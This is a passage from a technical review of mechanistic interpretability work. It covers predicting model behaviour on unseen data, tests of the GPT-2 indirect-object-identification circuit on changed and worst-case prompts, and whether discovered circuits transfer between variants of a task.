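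Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this kind of ambiguity on purpose. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings made from one type of bracket. A model could solve the training task perfectly by either of two rules:

- **Counting:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
- **Nesting:** the string is also properly balanced, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point.

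Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 models accepted every one, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%.

Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would follow by looking only at its attention on familiar strings. In "())(", the third position breaks the nesting rule because two brackets have closed and only one has opened. Some attention heads, at the end of a string, consistently gave such positions either more or less attention than all other positions. They predicted that a model with at least one of these heads would follow the nesting rule.

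Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule on most of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head, so the absence of one was much less informative about whether a model followed the rule.

The researchers also tested how well several predictors ranked models that weren't used to fit the predictors. The score in the table is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, and 0.5 is chance.

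| Predictor | Random split of the models | Training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a head that tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Depth and regularisation were the best predictors when similar models were available for comparison, but they were almost useless for new settings. Attention patterns still had some predictive value there, but general statistics that don't involve nesting predicted slightly better than the interpretable heads. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the particular account of what those heads do.

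The ablations weaken it further. Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so an ablation's effect on familiar strings was a poor predictor of its effect on new ones.

Some models even followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation. These had heads whose attention to violations depended on whether the last bracket was itself a violation. Li and colleagues conclude that a head can predict a rule while interfering with it, but the heads that predict the rule only partly overlap with those that interfere with it. The ablation result holds for heads sorted by their behaviour on the new strings, and a quarter of the heads that showed this attention pattern on familiar strings changed their behaviour on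 the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablation tended to make the models follow the nesting rule less.

Results were weaker on a second task, for which Li and colleagues analysed 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move "does", the main verb's auxiliary, to the front, although "doesn't" comes first. Having a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow this rule on most new ones, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Fifty-nine models had such a head, which implies that about 53 of the 79 followed the rule. That is about 67% of all the models, compared with only 76% of those with the head. Ablating the heads had almost no effect.

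### Predicting whether an answer is right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a single larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer a given prompt correctly. They started from mechanisms described in earlier research. For IOI, the model has to work out whether the answer is the first or second of two names, and this position is an intermediate variable in the account.

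Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed that variable on the new prompt:

1. The researchers search for the directions in the model's activations that encode the variable, using prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. They run the new prompt and patch only those directions into several of the correctly answered prompts.
3. If the variable should be "second name", each patched prompt should now produce its own second name. The more often this happens, the more likely the new answer is to be correct.

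In symbols, the patched activation is

r_patched = r_old − P·r_old + P·r_new

where P keeps only the chosen directions. Everything else in the old prompt stays as it was.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a linear classifier (a probe) that predicts correctness from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They tested five tasks and changed each in two ways, such as by adding typing errors or using a different language. The changes left the task the same but made the model less accurate. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so chance is again a score of 0.5. The table shows one change for each task, with the best of four versions of the confidence score.

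| Task | Prompts | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI | Original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? | Original | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| | Example cities from one country only | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
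| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Not recognising Harry Potter passages when told not to | Original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| | Longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest in 8 of the 10 changed settings and improved on the earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The difference was clearest in the price task, where the probe predicted better on the original prompts but fell close to chance when the currency symbol changed. Counterfactual simulation declined only slightly.

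Using the right activations wasn't enough. Huang and colleagues trained a probe on the activations that encode the price task's causal variables, but its score still fell from 0.955 to 0.693 with the new symbol. Their other new method, value probing, measures how clearly an activation encodes one of the variable's possible values. It scored 0.777 with the new symbol but only 0.611 on IOI with Chinese names.

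The advantage also depends on how much researchers know about the task. The multiple-choice questions range from abstract algebra to international law, so the only shared mechanism researchers could use was how the model selects an option. Counterfactual simulation was slightly worse than confidence on the original questions and only slightly better when the misleading option was present.

### What the successful predictions had in common

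Li and colleagues' results suggest that a useful predictor needn't cause the behaviour, while Huang and colleagues' suggest that causal features predict best. Both can be true because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues compared many models and used attention as a sign of the rule each had learned. Attention can serve as that sign even if it is only a by-product of learning the rule. Huang and colleagues compared many prompts in one model, where it helps to know whether a necessary step worked on each prompt.

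Huang and colleagues found that some early activations controlled the output very reliably when patched but were poor predictors of whether an answer was correct. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The most useful variables for predicting correctness were steps that the model needs and sometimes gets wrong.

Both studies also set an easier target than Friedman and colleagues did, whose proxies had to reproduce individual predictions. Li and colleagues predicted one of two broad outcomes for a whole model. Huang and colleagues predicted only whether the model would be right or wrong, using its activations on each new prompt. They didn't have to forecast how those activations would change, which the Dyck proxies failed to do.

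These results suggest checking whether the intermediate variable still controls the output on a new kind of text, rather than assuming that a simplified model will still match the original model there. They don't test whether an account carries over from encyclopaedia prose to source code.

That check requires a known mechanism, which researchers often don't have. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to predict from a model's internals whether a model that answers an olympiad-level mathematics problem correctly will still do so when the problem is changed. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses an account of how the model solves the problem.

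## The indirect object circuit under changed and worst-case prompts

For indirect object identification (IOI), researchers do have a detailed mechanism to check. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences from 15 templates to trace the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Other researchers have since repeated names in such sentences, looked for the sentences on which the circuit does worst, and traced a separate circuit for each sentence.

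### How the circuit finds the remaining name

The account describes a simple algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the giver and Mary, the right answer, is the recipient. The heads carry out the algorithm as follows:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John". Their output signals that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
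2. *Induction heads* provide the same information by another route. An earlier head has recorded at "went" that the previous token was "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went".
3. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. On average they give that position 0.51 of their attention.
4. *Name-mover heads*, also at "to", receive the information in their queries, which steers them away from "John". They give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average and raise its logit.

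In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the earlier "John". This is unusual, because on repeated random tokens induction heads promote the token that followed the first occurrence, which here would be "went".

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more. When they patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

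Two more groups of heads complicate the account. *Negative name-mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to. *Backup name-mover heads* copy the recipient's name mainly when the usual name movers are missing, so ablating all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

### The original evidence

GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes to later components.

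To test the finished circuit, they mean-ablated every attention head outside it and left the MLP blocks intact. They took the averages from sentences with the same template but three different names, which preserves the grammar and removes the repeated name. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The circuit was therefore incomplete, as the original paper reported.

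Wang and colleagues also used the account to design harder prompts. They added a sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away, so that both names occur twice. GPT-2 small assigned the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They didn't run the circuit by itself on these prompts.

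### Whether GPT-2 small can do the task

Two papers from 2026 report much lower scores for the model itself. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. Xu (2026) concludes in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that the model doesn't solve the task. In Xu's test, the model's first choice was correct on 13% of prompts, and it preferred the recipient to the giver on 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

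The choice of metric explains some of this. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only two names, but to be the model's first choice, the recipient has to beat every token in the vocabulary, including "the" and "them". OLMoE, a larger model that Xu also tested, preferred the recipient on 99.6% of prompts but made it the first choice on only 58.6%. If the 79.7% counts first choices, it's compatible with the original result, in which the recipient's average probability was only 49%.

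The metric can't explain the gap between Xu's 57% and the 99.3%, because both figures are based on the same comparison. Xu's sentences don't look harder either. They follow the familiar "When … and … went to the …" template with both name orders, and three models with about a billion active parameters preferred the recipient on at least 99.6% of the same 500 prompts. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, at about two percentage points for that many prompts.

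Tokenization is one possible cause, though this is a guess. Xu chose words that are single tokens for the three larger models, and any name that GPT-2 splits would distort a score based on single tokens. On balance, the evidence favours the original average logit difference of 3.56. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured 3.484 on 200 prompts they generated themselves. GPT-2 small therefore does seem to have the behaviour that the circuit is meant to explain.

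### Finding the prompts on which a circuit does worst

A circuit can match the model on average and still fail badly on particular prompts. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the IOI circuit and two others from earlier research:

- The *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with two digits above 94.
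- The *docstring* circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, completes the description of a Python function. One function takes the parameters order, match, fields, model, old and parent. Its docstring has already described "fields" and "model", so the next name should be "old".

For each test, they ran the full model on one prompt and the circuit on the same prompt, with the outputs of everything outside the circuit coming from a second prompt, the patch prompt. They then compared the two sets of next-token probabilities by their KL divergence:

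D = Σ M(token) × ln [M(token) / C(token)]

M is the model's probability for a token, C is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit reverses them, D is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the model is almost certain of a token, D is roughly −ln C for that token, so a score of 5 means the circuit gives it a probability below 1%.

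The researchers scored and ranked a million prompt pairs for each circuit. In their main experiment, any prompt could supply the patch for any other. In a second experiment, they used the matched pairs originally used to test the circuits. For IOI, matched prompts have the same place and object and differ only in the names.

| Circuit | Patch prompts | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
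| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 0.42 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 1.11 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

Switching from matched to arbitrary patch prompts raised the mean for IOI almost ninefold, with the same model, circuit and set of prompts. It also changed which circuit had the highest (worst) mean, from docstring to IOI. The table therefore can't show that circuits for code are less reliable than circuits for prose. The tasks and models also differ, and the docstring prompts are artificial, with random words such as "set song" as parameter descriptions.

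According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, arbitrary patches are fair because the stated IOI algorithm doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them should do no harm. This is a reasonable test of the claim that only names matter to the choice between names. But the divergence is measured over the whole vocabulary, and the original circuit was an account only of how the model chooses between two names.

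The IOI failures with arbitrary patches reflect this. In the worst one, the prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and the patch is "Then, Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The model's first choice is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them", which would be a sensible end to the patch sentence. The circuit's first choice was "them" in eight of the ten worst pairs and the right name in the other two.

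### Ordinary-looking sentences that still fail

The matched pairs are a better test of the original account, and the circuit fails on some of them too. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's first choice is "Stephen", but the circuit picks "Jacob", with a logit at least 6.6 above that of "Stephen". The circuit put the giver first in all ten of the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, so these failures would also show up in the logit difference, not just in a comparison of whole distributions.

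Some of the worst results may be due to the particular patch sentence used. In three of the five worst matched pairs, the patch sentence happens to have the giver's name where the test sentence has the recipient's. The other two pairs have no such overlap.

The objects show a clearer pattern. The prompts use only eight objects, and three of them (a ring, a kiss and a necklace) could count as romantic. These three appear in eight of the ten worst matched pairs, compared with about four expected by chance. With arbitrary patches, the researchers also grouped all the pairs by object and found that the extreme scores were especially high for kisses and necklaces. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they didn't look for those parts. This explanation doesn't fit basketballs well, which appear in four of the ten worst pairs with arbitrary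 patches and two of the ten worst matched pairs.

In the docstring task with arbitrary patches, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same patch prompt, a function with the parameters "file", "filename" and "files". The circuit often predicted "file", even when the function it was completing had no such parameter. With matched patches, it usually predicted a parameter of the right function, but one that had already appeared in the docstring. The researchers found no clear reason why the circuit did so much worse on some docstring prompts than on others.

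The greater-than circuit held up best. Even in the ten worst pairs with arbitrary patches, its top prediction matched the model's. Its highest divergence scores came from prompts with a late year, such as 1694, and a patch with an early one, such as 1601. Only five endings are possible after 94, against 98 after 01. This helps explain why such pairs rank highest, but it doesn't fully explain their scores. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five endings and the circuit over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0, but the highest score was 5.31.

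### Repeating the recipient's name

Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which the stated algorithm should fail. Their *DoubleIO* prompts repeat the recipient's name once, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to output. The *TripleIO* prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", so the recipient's name occurs three times and the giver's twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would choose John.

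They ran the full model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each type, then built a new circuit for each variant. The table shows the average logit differences.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.90 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.29 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.59 | 0.974 |

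The model does worse on the two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, but on average it still favours the right name. The original circuit does better than the model on both, and Nainani and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-perfect. They report that the model's accuracy on DoubleIO is about 89%. That figure may not be the share of correct answers, since the model's logit difference of 2.118 corresponds to a probability of 0.89 for the recipient when only the two names are considered. The same conversion gives 0.77 for the model on TripleIO, and 0.94 and 0.96 for the circuit on the two variants.

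A circuit that outperforms the model doesn't explain it well. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to the ablation and called the effect *S2 hacking*, where S2 is the second mention of the subject.

The original circuit's only route into the duplicate-token and induction heads is from the second "John". Wang and colleagues left out the other routes because they had little effect in the original sentences, where no other name occurs twice. When a researcher runs the circuit alone, mean ablation cuts off those routes. In a DoubleIO prompt, the circuit therefore detects the repeated "John" but not the repeated "Mary", so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary".

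The full model receives both signals. In it, head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, both counted from zero), one of the S-inhibition heads, divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, the head attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". The difference begins in a duplicate-token head in layer 3 and passes through two induction heads in layer 5.

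The model still gets most of these prompts right, probably because two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model. Both the model and the new DoubleIO circuit also do better when the recipient's name comes first, and Nainani and colleagues found an early head that mostly attends to whichever name comes first. They left to future work the rest of how the model chooses between two repeated names.

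The researchers built the new circuits by restoring the missing routes from the extra mentions of "Mary". The original circuit had 110 connections, and this added 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. The logit differences fell to about 77% and 79% of the model's, so the new circuits were worse at the task but closer to the model. A path-patching search over all the heads found no important head that the original circuit lacked.

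These results suggest that the account was incomplete and that the way it was measured was also flawed. The model uses the same heads on the longer prompts, but the account omitted connections that the model didn't use on the original sentences. Under the ablation, this omission improved the circuit's accuracy, so a test of accuracy alone would have counted the failure as a success.

### Tracing a circuit for a single prompt

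Averaging over prompts could also hide that a model does the task in several ways. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without patching. They use a method called ACC++ to investigate why a head attends from one token to another.

A head's attention score before softmax depends on the vector x at the current position, the vector y at the attended position, and a fixed matrix built from the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into pairs of directions, uₖ and vₖ, each with a strength σₖ:

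score = Σₖ (x · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · y)

A direction pair contributes strongly when x points along uₖ and y points along vₖ. Since x and y are sums of the outputs of earlier components, the method can divide the score further into contributions from one component along one direction. Franco and colleagues call each of these a signal. The tracing then works as follows:

1. Start with the components that directly favour the correct answer.
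2. For each head among them, estimate how much every incoming signal contributes to its attention.
3. Remove the signals one at a time, largest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become connections in the circuit.
4. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

They built 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced those that the model answered correctly. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their combined signals that appear in only one of them. For example, if two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100, there are 200 different signals in total, 100 of which appear in only one circuit, so the distance is 0.5. A clustering algorithm then grouped the circuits by distance.

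In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small groups that followed the wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

Franco and colleagues explain the GPT-2 result by the signals that reach head 9.9, one of the original name-mover heads. When the giver comes first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that seems to mean "second item in a pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the recipient comes first, that signal would mark the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure.

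This explanation fits other evidence about GPT-2. Wang and colleagues found that position mattered more than the name itself, and Nainani and colleagues found that name order affected performance. Name order also mattered for one sparse autoencoder feature, which was active only when the giver's name came first.

For Pythia, Franco and colleagues compared two wordings, "were working at the store" and "were commuting to the station". The second contains an extra "to" before the one at the end of the prompt. The circuit for the second wording has an additional use of head 4.5, which marks the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. This explains one pair of wordings, not all 15, and doesn't explain why GPT-2 is less affected by such changes.

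The threshold for attention depends on how many tokens a head can attend to, so longer wordings could produce different circuits partly because of the method. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's circuits didn't group by wording under the same threshold rule.

The descriptions of the signals are less well supported than the groups. Language models wrote each description from passages in which the signal was strong. In an automatic test, the descriptions fitted such passages significantly better than random ones for only 63% of a large sample of GPT-2's signals and 31% of Gemma-2 2B's. Franco and colleagues call these interpretations suggestive.

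The passages provide a small link between prose and code. The printed examples for the "second item" signal include the "2" in "arr2" after "arr1", and variables such as "ballY" after "ballX". A signal that helps the model find Kelly in a sentence about a garden is therefore also strong in source code. The researchers measured only its strength, so nobody has shown that it has the same function in code.

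A similar experiment tested the multilingual model mGPT on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts. Most of the same components appeared in all four languages. The signals grouped first by name order and then by language, so translations shared much, but not all, of the mechanism.

### Whether reuse and good averages are enough

A defender of the IOI circuit has two good replies to these results. First, all 26 heads were still important when the recipient's name occurred two or three times, and most of the heads in the isolated circuit kept nearly the same attention patterns. If GPT-2 had used a different mechanism on the new prompts, a search on them should have found different heads.

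That supports the list of components, and most of the functions assigned to them, but not the algorithm. "Discard every repeated name" gives no answer on a DoubleIO prompt, while GPT-2 usually gives the right one. The model is better described as suppressing repeated names to different degrees, depending partly on their positions. A reused head also doesn't necessarily receive the same information. Head 9.9 copies a name in both of GPT-2's groups of circuits, but the signals that direct it to that name point in nearly unrelated or even opposing directions.

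The second reply is that Wang and colleagues reported an average and never claimed that the circuit would match the model on every sentence. This is true, so one bad pair in a million doesn't refute their claim. They also published two of the circuit's weaknesses themselves.

It doesn't apply to the DoubleIO result, though, which is an average over 200 ordinary prompts. The worst-case failures occur in more than one or two pairs. With matched patches, 5% of the pairs had a divergence of at least 1.65, about four times the median. An average can also look good when the circuit is wrong on every prompt. If the model's logit difference is 3 on two prompts and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit recovers 100% on average.

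Researchers can also put a limit on a percentile, which is a stronger claim than an average but weaker than a guarantee. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the binomial distribution to calculate how many random pairs this requires. With 1,282 independent pairs, the value at the 96th percentile of the sample has at least a 95% probability of being at or above the true 95th percentile. A researcher could then say that the divergence does not exceed that value on at least 95% of such pairs. This works only for the kind of prompt in the sample, and no finite sample can limit the maximum in the same way. Someone would have to write prompts with other gifts to find out whether the problem with kisses and necklaces extends to them.

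Researchers could also use the failures to improve an account. Nainani and colleagues did this by restoring the missing connections, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose adding worst-case scores to the automatic search for circuits. Later work uses worst-case ablations while training a decomposition of a model. For the romantic objects, the next step would be to search for components that, when restored, correct the circuit on "kiss" and "necklace" and leave it unchanged on "drink". If such components exist, the account is incomplete on those sentences. If the failures disappear when the replacement values are averages rather than outputs from a single patch prompt, most of the problem is in the measurement.

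## Circuits found on one variant of a task and tested on another

Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt, but most researchers collect a few hundred prompts for a task, measure how much each connection in the model matters on each prompt, and average the results into one circuit. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery*, Rai and colleagues examine this averaging and test whether a circuit found on one version of a task also explains other versions.

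### How averaging produces a single circuit

The most direct way to score a connection, or edge, is to replace what flows along it with its value from a corrupted prompt and record how much the logit difference changes. This takes a separate run for each edge, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million of them. Rai and colleagues therefore mostly use an approximation called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients):

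score of edge e on prompt x ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × average gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the logit difference changes with the activation. EAP-IG averages this gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. The researchers then average each edge's score over all the prompts and keep the highest-ranked edges, which are the top 5% in most of their experiments.

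Suppose half the prompts depend only on edges A and B, and the other half only on C and D, with each edge scoring 1 where it is used and 0 elsewhere. All four edges then average 0.5. If every prompt instead depended on all four edges with a score of 0.5, the averages would be identical and so would the circuit. Averaging therefore loses information about which edges matter together.

Averaging scores across prompts can also leave edges out of a circuit. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 0. If the model uses a mechanism on only 5% of the prompts, its edges average 0.05 even if they score 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, so an edge that scores 0.1 everywhere ranks above them. A circuit found on mixed text will therefore tend to favour the mechanisms the model uses on the most common kind of text.

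### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks to see what discovery would return. One pair combined two-number sums such as "10 + 50 =" with entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box. If the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Each circuit came from 600 prompts, and the researchers tested it on 200 new prompts from each task. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the faithfulness scores were:

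| Circuit found on | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. (Its lead of 0.10 on entity binding is about what a different sample of test prompts could produce.) But it doesn't represent a shared mechanism, because only 28% of its edges appear in both single-task circuits. Another 15% appear only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

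All three circuits are the same size, and the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges. It still performs just as well on arithmetic, so much of the arithmetic circuit must be unnecessary. Five per cent of a million edges seems to be enough for two mechanisms, but a smaller circuit might have had room for only one.

Results were similar in GPT-2 for IOI and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mixed circuit matched the dedicated circuit once IOI prompts made up just 40% of the mixture.

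Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that scores well on all of them. With EAP, a cruder scoring method that uses a single gradient, the mixture of arithmetic and entity binding on Llama gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding. Some tasks are also less distinct than others, since Llama's sequence-completion circuit scored 0.55 on arithmetic. Rai and colleagues claim only that circuit discovery can merge mechanisms and that a high faithfulness score doesn't reveal the merging.

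A circuit can fail to transfer between two tasks even when both use the same components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were found with EAP-IG, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their tasks but varied from prompt to prompt. The median share of a prompt's circuit that also belonged to the circuit for the task as a whole was about 4% for neurons and 89% for whole components.

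The two results are compatible because Li and Subramani tested which components are necessary for a task, while Rai and colleagues tested which connections are sufficient for it. A model could use the same MLP blocks for sums and for boxes but connect them differently.

### Testing 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues then looked for differences within a task. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. The variants differ in complexity (two or three people), syntax (active or passive) or kind of label (names or letters). They compared variants of the same task that differ in one of these ways, in up to three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

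For each pair, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. When a circuit from variant i runs on prompts from variant j, its shortfall is

Δ = score of j's own circuit on j − score of i's circuit on j

The transfer counts as a failure if Δ exceeds a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on each, and recorded the difference between the two scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile. For each pair of variants, they used the larger of the two floors. The median floor was 0.056.

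| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task.

The noise floor measures only the variation from resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuit fixed. A new sample of discovery prompts can also give a different circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) confirm this for EAP-IG in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, even when the new prompts come from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the final step, where choosing a fixed set of edges turns small fluctuations in the averages into different circuits.

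The tables in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery* suggest that this could matter a lot. Qwen's circuit for two-item lists scored 0.80 on such lists in the mixing experiment but 1.10 in the transfer tests. Llama's IOI circuit scored 1.06 in the mixing experiment and 0.90 in the transfer tests. Different prompts or some other detail of the set-up could explain these differences, but the floor wouldn't reflect either. The Qwen difference exceeds the largest floor in the analysis, 0.219, and the Llama difference exceeds the largest floor for IOI on that model, 0.047.

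This makes the results near the threshold doubtful. In three of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one of the two shortfalls was at most 0.02 above the floor. In the other four pairs, both shortfalls were well above it.

### What one-way transfer may mean

In some of the 86 one-way pairs, one mechanism seems to contain the other. Llama's circuit for IOI with three people scored 0.98 on two-person sentences, higher than the 0.90 scored by the circuit found on those sentences. The two-person circuit scored only 0.57 on three-person sentences, where the three-person circuit scored 0.98. The simplest explanation is that the two-person account is incomplete, because its prompts never used the parts that handle a third name.

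Other one-way results may reflect the circuit search more than the model. The GPT-2 circuit found on passive sentences accounted poorly for those same sentences, scoring only 0.52, while a circuit found on active sentences scored 0.85 on them. The pair counts as one-way because the passive circuit fell short by 0.13 on active sentences.

The definition of failure also excludes circuits that overshoot. Qwen's circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, which counts as a successful transfer because the two-item circuit scored 1.11. The two-item circuit scored 0.68 on eight-item lists, against 1.06 for the eight-item circuit, so this pair also counts as transferring in only one direction. If the criterion were distance from 1, transfer would fail in both directions. The isolated IOI circuit overshot in the same way on sentences that repeat both names.

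### The first and last items in a list

One of the largest gaps came from changing only which item in an eight-item list the question is about. On Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.27 on questions about the last, while the circuit found on last-item questions scored 0.93. (The main text of Rai and colleagues also gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on first-item questions, but their full table gives 0.80.) The first-item circuit still scored 0.68 on questions about the seventh item, so the decline wasn't steady.

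In Qwen, the last-item circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first item, so transfer between the two variants counts as failing in only one direction. In Llama, it failed in both directions.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used patching to show that the way a model retrieves an item does depend on its position. Suppose the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers patched the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the original. The model's new answer shows what those activations carried:

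- "jam" if they carried a position, because jam is second in the original list
- "ale" if they carried Ann's name, because the original pairs her with ale
- "pie" if they carried a pointer to the answer itself

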